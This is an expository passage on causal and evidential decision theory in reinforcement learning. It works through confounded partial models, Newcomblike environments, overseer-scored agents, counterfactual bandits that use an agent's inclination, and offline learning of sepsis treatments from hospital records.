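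This is a good answer for a simple program, but a learner may not use every input it has access to. The formula requires the learner to condition on the causes of its acts, and designers often build learners that keep only a summary of what they saw, or that pass different information to different parts of the system. Demski's robots, whose beliefs cannot draw on their own values, are an extreme case. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart state the condition in terms of what the learner itself could do. Conditional probabilities may mislead when the learner could not follow the policy (the rule for choosing acts) that produced the data. The coach, for example, could not follow the rule "shoot if healthy and close".

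Other recent work sounds less optimistic. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, argues that agents without a causal model of their environment are prone to learn spurious correlations. Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-based Policy Optimization*, hold that this is true whether or not a learner plans with a model of the environment. But their main worry is what happens when conditions change. An agent can be right about the effects of its acts and still rely on a correlation between two things it observes, such as a sign and a danger, that may not hold elsewhere. Choosing acts at random doesn't break that kind of correlation. Much like Schulte and Poupart, Briglia argues in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has done best where agents see everything relevant and learn online from their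 current policy, and that confounding becomes a problem outside those conditions.

### When a planner misreads its own past

An agent can also be opaque to itself because of its design. Many agents plan with a learned model that predicts the results of their acts. Predicting everything the agent will see, such as every frame of a video, takes a lot of computation, so designers often use a partial model that predicts only the rewards. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) show in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that such a model can bring the spurious correlation back, even when the agent has learned only from its own experience.

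In the paper's example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability, and then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. The best policy in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

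Suppose the agent has visited the forest 1,000 times and reacted correctly in 90% of cases. It met 500 teddies and hugged 450 of them, and it met 500 grizzlies and hugged 50. The partial model receives the sequence of acts and the final reward, but not which bear the agent met. For the sequence "visit the forest, then hug", it learns the average reward over those 500 hugs:

(450 × 1 + 50 × (−0.5)) / 500 = 0.85

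This is more than 0.6, so an agent that plans with the model goes to the forest. But an agent that hugged every bear it met would earn only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The model estimates the conditional value of hugging, but planning requires the interventional value.

The bear corresponds to the lesion. It influenced both the hug and the reward, but the model has no record of it, so the planner in effect treats its intention to hug as evidence that the bear will be a teddy. When the agent chose to hug, it could see the bear that influenced its choice, but the planner never received that information.

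The error grows as the agent gets better at handling bears:

| Correct reactions in the past | Model's forecast for "visit, then hug" | What the agent really averaged in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Once the agent reacts correctly more than about 73% of the time, the forecast exceeds 0.6 and the agent leaves home. An agent that had chosen at random between hugging and running would have learned the correct figure of 0.25. But Rezende and colleagues point out that in a complex environment, an agent that acts at random may take far too long to reach any situation worth learning about. They also mention a medical version of the error, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

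Their remedy is to also give the model information about a step between what the agent saw and what it did. The simplest choice is the act the agent intended before any random exploration. Suppose the agent looks at the bear, forms an intention, and occasionally does something else at random. The intention then screens off the act from the bear, just as the craving screened off smoking from the lesion.

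From the same 1,000 visits, the model learns that the agent will intend to hug half the time. After that intention, 90% of the bears are teddies and a hug is worth 0.85. When the agent intends to run, 10% are teddies and a hug is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The planner treats the coming intention as a chance event outside its control and chooses the best act for each case, which is to hug after intending to hug and run after intending to run. The forest is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.43, and the agent stays at home. Random exploration is essential because without it the agent would never hug after intending to run, and the model could not learn what happens then.

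Rezende and colleagues trained agents entirely inside the two kinds of model, using past behaviour that was 90% correct in the forest. Over 50 runs, agents with the ordinary partial model expected to earn more than 0.6 but earned less. Those with the corrected model stayed at home and correctly predicted their earnings. Agents trained in the ordinary model also scored lower in a small version of the game Pac-Man. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the ordinary model overestimated the chance of finding food, while the corrected model predicted food about half the time.

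MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a partial model of this kind, was affected less than Rezende and colleagues had expected. One reason is that it also estimates the value of its first action separately. The agent decides to visit the forest before it sees any bear, so its average reward after that decision contains no hidden information. The error enters only with the second action, and a correct estimate for the first makes the program less likely to explore that branch of the plan. This protection is partial because the program gives less weight to the correct estimate as it searches further ahead.

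### When the environment responds to the policy

Randomising an act reveals its effect only if the environment does not respond to the agent's general tendency to choose it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its makers let it choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it has chosen and treat it the same either way, so the trial may well favour careful driving. But if the makers then sell many cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys take longer than in the trial, and some of the safety gain disappears. Researchers have reported human drivers bullying cautious cars in this way.

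Bell and colleagues study Newcomb's problem in this form. The predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each option, but cannot foresee the particular choice. The large prize is 10 and the small one is 5. With p for the probability of taking one box, the opaque box is full with probability p, and the expected rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Whatever the agent's policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only one. But the agent's average reward over all its choices is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 if it always takes both boxes to 10 if it always takes one.

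Their results concern value-based learners, which estimate the value of each act, as the agent in the lesion world did, and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other act would earn more for an agent that follows it. Otherwise the agent would eventually discover that another act earned more and change its policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that starts by taking both earns 5, earns nothing when it tries taking only one, and so continues to take both. It then behaves like a follower of CDT and earns half of what it could.

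The theorem does not guarantee that the agent settles. Take an ε-greedy agent that averages all its past rewards, experiments 1% of the time, and has begun with a long run of taking one box. It earns about 10 each time. When it experiments with taking both boxes, it earns about 15, because the predictor expects it to take one, and soon taking both has the higher average. The agent switches, but now the predictor expects it to take both, so it earns about 5. That pulls the average for taking both back below 10, and the agent returns to one box. This cycle repeats indefinitely, with the agent taking one box about 98% of the time. The result fits neither decision theory, because the agent averages rewards from periods when the predictor expected different things.

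In other problems, none of the policies an agent can adopt is stable. Bell and colleagues give a version of Death in Damascus without travel costs, in which survival is worth 10 and Death knows the agent's policy. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. An ε-greedy agent always strongly favours one option, so it can never settle on an even mixture. If it mostly stays in Damascus, Death waits there and Aleppo starts to look better. After it switches to Aleppo, Death waits there instead and Damascus starts to look better.

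Agents that choose more smoothly can do better. A softmax agent takes each act with a probability that rises gradually with the act's estimated value, and it becomes more decisive over time. Bell and colleagues tested such agents on a version of the problem where being caught in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so that the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The agents reliably learned this policy if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which any softmax agent that comes close to the one ratifiable policy tends to drift away, and they proved that the agent almost surely never settles. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss was ten times as bad as a win was good, agents kept changing which move they favoured, at longer and longer intervals.

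These results depend on a predictor that knows the policy but not the individual choice. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor can foresee each choice with a fixed accuracy, including the result of any coin the agent tosses. With a reliable predictor, the agent's average rewards match the values that EDT assigns, so it learns to take one box. The correlation survives the agent's experiments because MacDermott and colleagues' condition for a valid trial, that the coin be outside the predictor's reach, no longer holds. Schulte and Poupart's formula does not help either, because the agent can see how its coin landed but always does what the coin dictates.

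The outcome also depends on what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Such an agent would compare the 10 it earns by always taking one box with the 5 it earns by always taking both, and take one box, as EDT recommends.

### Who sets the score

So far the reward has come directly from the outcome, but designers often have a person or another program score what the agent does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer. The overseer scores each act by the expected value of its results, calculated with either conditional probabilities, as in EDT, or interventional ones, as in CDT. The agent can also use either theory when it tries to maximise its score. Oesterheld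 asks whether the overseer's theory or the agent's determines what the agent does.

Whether the overseer's decision theory matters depends on what the overseer sees. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, if the overseer counts the money before giving a score, the score depends only on the money and not on the overseer's theory. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, and one that follows EDT takes one.

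Suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent took but never learns how much was in them. An overseer who uses EDT gives 900,000 points for one box and 101,000 for both. The agent's choice causes its score, so even an agent that follows CDT takes one box. An overseer who uses CDT, and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, gives 500,000 points for one box and 501,000 for both, so every agent takes both.

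| Agent follows | Overseer follows | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

The same thing can happen in the lesion world if an overseer never checks for cancer and instead scores each act from the population's records. Smoking then scores −17.5 and abstaining −7.6. An agent that tries both acts at random learns these scores accurately and abstains. Randomizing removes any confounding between the agent's act and its score, but the overseer's scores already include the spurious correlation.

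CDT and EDT agree that, once the agent has acted, the conditional probability gives the best estimate of how things turned out. But if the overseer cannot see the outcome and gives this estimate as the score, it will train the agent to behave as EDT recommends. An overseer that believes in CDT must therefore give a score it considers less accurate to get the behaviour it considers rational. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to govern the agent's behaviour should have the overseer give the score before it observes any results, although this may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the act and the results, its theory and the agent's need to match.

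Oesterheld considers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and leaves open which theory best describes existing learning methods.

### One act or a whole policy

Agents usually make many decisions in a row, and for EDT this raises a further question about what to count as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find two natural answers. When an action-evidential agent predicts what it will observe next, it conditions on its past and on the act it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it plans to do later:

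Action-evidential: P(next observation | past, next act)

Policy-evidential: P(next observation | past, next act, later policy)

Causal: P(next observation | past, do(next act))

CDT has only one form, because an intervention on a later act tells the agent nothing about what comes before it.

Their example replaces the lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite. The agent might meet a kitten later, and before then it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor, though it still refuses to pet the kitten. A causal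 agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

The policy-evidential agent neglects its health because of a choice it may never face. The planner in the forest made a similar inference when it took a later hug as evidence about the bear it would meet first. Everitt and colleagues limit such reasoning by allowing only plans that the agent would still want to carry out when the time came. An agent cannot make rain less likely by planning to act out of character if it rains. A plan to hug any bear would fail this test too, since the agent would rather run once it saw a grizzly.

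In two sequential versions of Newcomb's problem, both kinds of evidential agent behave alike. In the first, they can look into the opaque box before choosing, but they refuse because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. In the second, agents can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines them $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if the predictor has not yet made the forecast, and then takes one box. Evidential agents don't buy it because they would take one box anyway.

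Even a causal agent's behaviour depends on how its designer describes the world. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, the designer decides which uncertain facts belong to a hidden state that existed before the agent acted and which are chance events that come later. Two models can give identical probabilities for everything the agent does and observes but divide the uncertainty differently. The evidential agents act the same under both. But if the designer puts no uncertain facts into the hidden state, intervening on an act gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it, and the causal agent, too, refuses to pet the kitten.

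## Using the agent's first inclination as a clue

An agent that chooses by coin toss learns the true effects of its acts, but it ignores the act it was about to choose, which may have been a sign of hidden facts. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino where a player who uses this information can win 50% more often than one who chooses by coin toss.

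### The greedy casino

The casino installs its slot machines in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. (The pairs come from a later version of the story, in the 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues.) Sober gamblers are drawn to the quiet machine and drunk ones to the blinking machine, though none of them notices that drink or blinking affects their choice. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and half of the time machine 1 is the one that blinks. The machines can sense whether a player is drunk, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly. Each row of the table covers a quarter of all plays.

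| Gambler | Blinking machine | Drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Machine 2 | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Machine 1 | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time.

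The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check this, state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and assign them to machines at random. These gamblers win (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time on machine 1 and (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30% on machine 2. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires.

A gambler who always played the machine they were *not* drawn to would win (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45% of the time. Nobody could do better, even knowing who was drunk and which machine was blinking, because in every row the better machine is the one the gambler is not drawn to.

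The inspectors miss this policy because they average over it:

| | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn to machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Drawn to machine 2 | 45% | 15% |
| Everyone, assigned at random | 30% | 30% |

A coin toss sends equal numbers of both kinds of gambler to each machine, so the two machines have exactly the same win rate in the trial. The inspectors' figures are correct, and a larger trial would only confirm them. Watching ordinary gamblers doesn't reveal a difference either, since they win 15% of the time on both machines.

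### The regret decision criterion

The casino is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Standard methods look for the machine with the highest average payout when the player picks it regardless of anything else. With Y = 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, they choose the act a that maximises:

E(Y | do(a))

The 2015 paper by Bareinboim and colleagues replaces this with the regret decision criterion. If x is the act the agent was inclined to, the agent should choose the a that maximises:

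E(Y | do(a), inclined to x)

In the casino, this means playing whichever of the two machines the agent is not drawn to. In other problems, the criterion may favour following the inclination, as it did for the planner that hugged bears only after intending to.

The original notation is E(Y with X set to a | X = x), which combines what a person would naturally do with what happens when they do something else. This makes it a counterfactual quantity, and Bareinboim and colleagues rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion in their 2026 introduction. They prove there that the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, since an agent can always respond the same way to every inclination. The two are equally good if no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the outcome. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded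 Reward*, Skalnes (2022) uses the causal graph to work out when they coincide.

With only two machines, the inspectors could have found the better policy by combining their results with the records of ordinary gamblers. Half of the people they sent to machine 2 would have gone there anyway, and such people win 15% of the time. Let q be the win rate of the other half, who were drawn to machine 1. Then:

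0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45

This fails with three machines. The people sent to machine 3 would include some drawn to machine 1 and some drawn to machine 2, and the learner cannot work out two unknown win rates from one average. So the learner has to record which machine each person was inclined to choose.

### Interrupting the agent before it acts

In counterfactual randomisation, the experimenter lets the agent form an intention, interrupts it just before it acts, records the intention, and then tosses a coin to decide the act. In an ordinary randomised trial, the coin replaces the agent's natural choice, and nobody learns what the agent would have chosen.

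The 2015 paper builds this into Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. An ordinary Thompson sampler counts wins and losses for each machine. Before each play, it draws at random a win rate that would be plausible given each machine's record, and it plays the machine with the higher draw. The draws for a machine with a short record vary widely, so the sampler keeps trying that machine until it has enough evidence. The causal version works as follows:

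1. Before it starts, it takes the win rates of ordinary gamblers as its estimates for the cases in which it will follow its inclination.
2. On each play, it registers the machine it is drawn to and waits.
3. It compares its estimated win rates for the two machines, given that inclination.
4. It makes a random draw for each machine, using only the results recorded for that inclination. It then shrinks the draw for the machine that looks worse, multiplying it by one minus the gap between the two estimates. With estimates of 15% and 45%, it multiplies the worse machine's draw by 0.7.
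5. It plays the machine with the higher draw and adds the result to the record for that inclination and that machine.

Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each to compare this method with an ordinary Thompson sampler and with one that kept separate records for each inclination but didn't use the ordinary gamblers' results. They also tried a second casino, where machine 1 wins more often among people who follow their inclination (40% against 15%), but machine 2 wins slightly more often when a coin decides (37.5% against 35%). Going against the inclination is again the best policy, winning 45% of the time.

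The measure was regret, the expected number of wins lost compared with a player who knew the hidden conditions and always chose the better machine.

| Method | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Records the inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Records it and uses ordinary gamblers' results | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure is what one would expect from a player who learned nothing, because winning 30% of the time instead of 45% means 150 fewer wins in 1,000 plays. Other standard methods, including ε-greedy, also did no better in the greedy casino than choosing machines at random. Nearly all of the improvement came from recording the inclination. The ordinary gamblers' results mostly saved the learner from having to discover for itself how badly it did when it followed its inclinations. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for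 Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney et al.) develops this way of combining data from watching, from experiments and from recorded intentions.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, define counterfactual randomisation more generally and ask when it is physically possible. Sometimes the experimenter can learn the natural choice by asking, or from a gesture just before the decision. In other cases, the experimenter can leave a fact alone and randomise only how something else perceives it. Suppose auditors suspect that software which issues speeding tickets from camera footage is biased against red cars. Giving drivers cars of random colours would not isolate the software's bias, because the colour might also change how fast people drive. The auditors can instead recolour cars in the footage at random. The real colour still affects the driving as usual, and only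 the colour the software sees changes.

### Is the inclination just another observation?

In the published NIPS reviews of the 2015 paper, one reviewer objected that the problem was "just" a contextual bandit, where the player sees some information before each choice and learns the payouts separately for each thing it might see. If the inclination is part of that information, existing methods solve the problem. Another reviewer remarked that a player could do well in the greedy casino by replacing the two machines with two options, "the intuition arm and the counter-intuition arm", and would quickly learn to play the second.

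In their reply, the authors agreed that treating the intention as context was the core of their proposal. They argued that nobody working on bandits had distinguished the intended act from the one performed, and that this distinction lets a learner make proper use of records of people who simply did what they wanted. That is a fair description of the contribution, because the mathematics is familiar once the intention is recorded. The simulations support this description, since the method that only recorded the intention already removed over 90% of the regret in the greedy casino.

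The reviewers also worried that the examples were artificial and that being able to measure an intention before someone acts is a strong assumption. The reply was that it is enough to interrupt a reasoning agent before it carries out its choice. This is easy with a program that computes a provisional choice, but harder with people, who may not have settled on anything by then.

### Comparison with the tickle defence

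The 2015 paper does not mention the tickle defence, but its method and the tickle defence both use an inclination as a stand-in for the hidden cause behind it. In the lesion world, smoking is the better act with or without the lesion, so noticing a craving corrects an EDT agent's reasoning but never changes which act is better. In the casino, however, the hidden conditions determine which machine is better, so the agent's choice should depend on its inclination.

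In the lesion world, the regret decision criterion gives the same figures as Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, except that it uses an intention where Jeffrey's test uses a decision. It recommends smoking regardless of which act the person was about to choose.

In the casino, only the gambler's first inclination is a clue to the conditions they face, because drink and blinking lights produced it, while a later switch comes from knowing the win rates. A gambler who was drawn to machine 1 and switched to machine 2 still faces the conditions that drew them to machine 1, and under those conditions machine 2 wins 45% of the time. If the final choice were also treated as a clue, neither machine would seem to pass Jeffrey's test, because a gambler who had settled on either one should expect the other to be better.

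Once an agent has noted its first inclination, CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. CDT takes into account all the agent's evidence about the state of the world, including the inclination. EDT leads to the same recommendation as long as the hidden conditions influence the final choice only through the inclination.

Using the first inclination as a clue depends on keeping it separate from later thoughts. The 2026 introduction notes that agents may change their minds several times while deliberating, and counts the last choice before the interruption as the intention. But a gambler who has studied the win rates may start to feel drawn to the machine they expect to end up playing. The recorded rates would then no longer apply to that gambler, because they came from people who had not studied them.

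### Two doctors' intentions

An inclination can depend heavily on hidden facts and still be useless as a clue. *Counterfactual Randomization* (Forney and Bareinboim, 2018) describes two imaginary drugs that each cure 70% of patients in a randomised trial. Which drug is better for a given patient depends on whether the patient is wealthy and whether they asked for a particular drug, but nobody records either fact. Both facts influence one doctor's choice of drug, while only wealth influences a second doctor's choice. The table groups patients by what each doctor would have prescribed and shows the recovery rates for each group. Each row covers a quarter of patients.

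| First doctor would prescribe | Second doctor would prescribe | Recovery on drug A | Recovery on drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 70% | 90% |
| A | B | 70% | 50% |
| B | A | 80% | 70% |
| B | B | 60% | 70% |

Each drug cures 70% of patients whichever drug the first doctor intended to give, so a researcher who checked only that doctor's intentions would find no sign of confounding. Knowing only the second doctor's intention helps a little. Drug B cures 80% of the patients for whom this doctor would have chosen A, and drug A cures 65% of the others, so giving each patient the drug this doctor would not have chosen cures 72.5% on average. Someone who knows both doctors' intentions can pick the better drug in each row and cure 77.5%.

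Forney and Bareinboim prove that adding another doctor's intention never lowers the best achievable recovery rate. But it also divides the patients into smaller groups, which slows learning, so they suggest grouping doctors whose intentions always agree. They also propose that in ordinary clinical trials, before patients are randomly assigned drugs, doctors state what they would have prescribed.

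### When nobody can be overruled

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the data that the regret decision criterion needs may not exist. The objection is weaker within a trial, where treatment is assigned at random anyway and asking for an intention adds little difficulty. It is much stronger in everyday care, where about half of patients with chronic illnesses do not take the medicines their doctors prescribe.

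Della Penna and colleagues therefore study a learner that can only recommend a treatment. The patient decides what to do, and the learner then sees what the patient did and how well they fared. What the patient did is a clue to hidden facts, much like an inclination, but it comes too late to guide the recommendation, so the learner can use it only when deciding which act to credit with the result.

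Suppose half of the patients are healthy and always take a certain treatment, while the other half are less healthy and take it only if the learner recommends it. Without treatment, the healthy patients would score 1 on some scale of wellbeing and the others 0. The treatment lowers everyone's score by 0.25. If the learner recommends it to a random half of patients, the averages are:

| The learner credits each result to | Average for treatment | Average for no treatment |
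|---|---|---|
| What it recommended | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| What the patient did | 0.42 | 0 |
| Its recommendation, counting only patients who followed it | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the first method shows that the treatment is harmful, but it understates the harm by half because half of the patients ignore the advice. The other two methods make the treatment look good because every healthy patient they count took it, leaving only less healthy patients untreated. Stirn and Jebara (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, relate the first method to intention-to-treat analysis in medical trials, which has the same strength and weakness.

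Crediting what the patient did can still be the best method when people ignore advice for reasons unrelated to their health, because it gives the undiluted effect of the treatment and requires fewer patients. Since it is not known in advance whether this is the case, Della Penna and colleagues run three learners, one for each method, and a fourth that learns which of them to use. Because one of the three always credits the recommendation, the combined learner cannot keep making bad choices indefinitely.

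In simulations based on a large stroke trial, the best version of this learner saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best method that ignored what patients did. The improvement is modest, but it didn't require overruling anyone. Stirn and Jebara extend the approach to cases where the learner never finds out what the patient did and has to infer it from the results.

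### Teams of people and machines

The 2026 introduction applies the regret decision criterion to a series of decisions. In one example, a program decides when to restock a shop. It can observe the stock level, but hidden factors, such as changes in demand, influence both the manager's intentions and the results. Bareinboim and colleagues treat the manager's intention as part of the current situation, alongside the stock level. For each combination of the two, the program learns the reward for each act and what is likely to follow, including what the manager will want to do next. Ordinary planning methods can then find the best policy.

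In the example, going against the manager earns an average reward of 0.9 at each step and following the manager earns 0.1, whatever the stock level. No policy based on stock alone does as well as always reversing the manager's choice. In simulations with ten decisions in a row, a learner that ignored intentions kept losing reward at a steady rate, while one that intercepted them lost less and less as it learned.

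Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a person should stay involved even after the program has finished learning, as long as they have relevant information that the program lacks. The person need not be good at the task, since the shop manager and the gamblers are useful because they are reliably wrong.

Consulting a person takes up their time, so the introduction also considers a limit on how often the program can ask. A self-driving car, for instance, might ask for its driver's input during at most 10% of the journey. The program first decides whether to ask, based on what it can observe. If it asks, it uses the person's intention to help choose an action. In simulations, a 10% limit did only slightly better than full autonomy, while a 90% limit did almost as well as always asking.

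The model assumes that the person keeps forming intentions in the same way. A manager who noticed that the program always did the opposite of what they asked might start asking for the opposite of what they wanted, and the program would then have to relearn what their requests meant.

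## Learning from other people's choices

The coin-tossing agent learned to smoke because it made its own choices. An offline agent learns from a record of other people's choices. Those people often had reasons that nobody wrote down, and those reasons may also have affected the results.

Suppose a learner receives the record of the 1,000 people in the lesion world, which lists each person's choice and health but not whether they had the lesion. It averages the rewards that followed each act, as the coin-tossing agent did. Smokers average 10 − 27.5 = −17.5 and abstainers −7.6, so the learner abstains. A record of a million people would give it the same two averages with more precision.

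Acting on what it has learned may not correct the mistake. If the learner abstains over many lives, it gets cancer in 14% of them, and its estimate for abstaining falls from −7.6 to −14. That is still better than its estimate of −17.5 for smoking, so a learner that doesn't explore will keep abstaining and never find out that smoking is really worth −4.

Schulte and Poupart discuss a program that learns to drive from a record of the speeds and positions of cars. The human drivers also watched the tail lights of the car in front, but the record leaves out the lights. The drivers may have followed another car closely only while its brake lights were off. Following closely then looks safe in the record, but a program that does it regardless of the brake lights will have accidents that the drivers avoided.

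The error can also cost money. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, imagines a program that learns to price airline tickets from past sales. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so the program may infer that higher prices attract customers. One remedy is to use an instrumental variable, which influences the choice but has no other connection with the outcome. Fuel costs affect ticket prices but not people's wish to travel, so if sales change when fuel costs do, the change in price caused it.

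The lesion world could have an instrument too, such as cigarette prices. Suppose cigarettes are cheap in half of the towns, for reasons unrelated to the lesion, and 42% of people smoke there, compared with 22% elsewhere. In both kinds of town, 14% of people get cancer. A learner can work out that the extra smoking has caused no extra cancer without knowing that the lesion exists. But many records contain no suitable instrument, and Shao warns that the necessary assumptions often fail in practice.

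### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the records of past patients to look for a better policy.

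They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, using 48 recorded variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours, the program could choose among 25 dose combinations. It received +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The policy it learned used less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. On records from 128 other hospitals, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's advice.

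Confounding by indication is common in these records, because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively. The 48 variables capture part of the difference in severity, but a doctor may notice things that nobody enters in the database.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how easily such a program goes wrong in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. (Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also worked on this paper.) They trained policies on sepsis patients from the same database, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so nothing in them contradicted the conclusion that minimal treatment might be better.

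They also examined a piece of apparent evidence for the program's policy, the finding that patients do best when their doses match its advice. Mortality plotted against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose formed a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, but they got similar curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For the never-treat policy, the gap is the dose the patient received, and patients on high doses died more often because they were sicker. The other policies mostly recommended doses far smaller than the largest ones in the data, so their curves were similar.

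A more rigorous method is importance sampling, which reweights past patients' records to resemble those the new policy would have produced. If the policy names a single treatment for each situation, only patients whose doctors' choices matched it at every step count. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 did. These patients were atypical, with stays averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. In one version of this test, never treating anyone scored best, because the patients who had received neither drug were the least ill.

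Even the way patients were grouped had a large effect on the recommendations. In a simplified version with 100 groups, only about 26% of the recommendations stayed the same when the grouping was rerun from a different random start.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician on similar grounds. In most runs of their reconstruction, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug score came only from the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias would have made the AI Clinician mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors chose fairly often.

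This answers only the crudest form of the objection. Patients who look alike in the record may still differ in subtler ways that it doesn't show, and those differences could bias the program towards more treatment as well as less. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called the system "nowhere near ready" to direct patients' treatment.

Later work has addressed narrower questions. The 2025 OVISS study examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors use if the first, norepinephrine, is not enough. It used the records of more than 14,000 patients, some to train a program and the rest to test it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the program recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, rather than the usual 0.37. OVISS projected that following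 the program would cut the odds of death by 19%.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the OVISS data omitted important influences on both treatment and survival, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. The E-value was only 1.46, so a hidden factor linked to both early vasopressin and survival by risk ratios of 1.46 could account for the entire benefit. In the Coronary Drug Project, hidden differences between good and poor adherers produced a spurious gap with an E-value of 3.1.

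A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin was already under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reached 0.4. In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that earlier vasopressin had brought no benefit among 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals. Europa Press's *Sepsis* (2026) attributed the same finding to researchers at Intermountain Health, the trial's sponsor.

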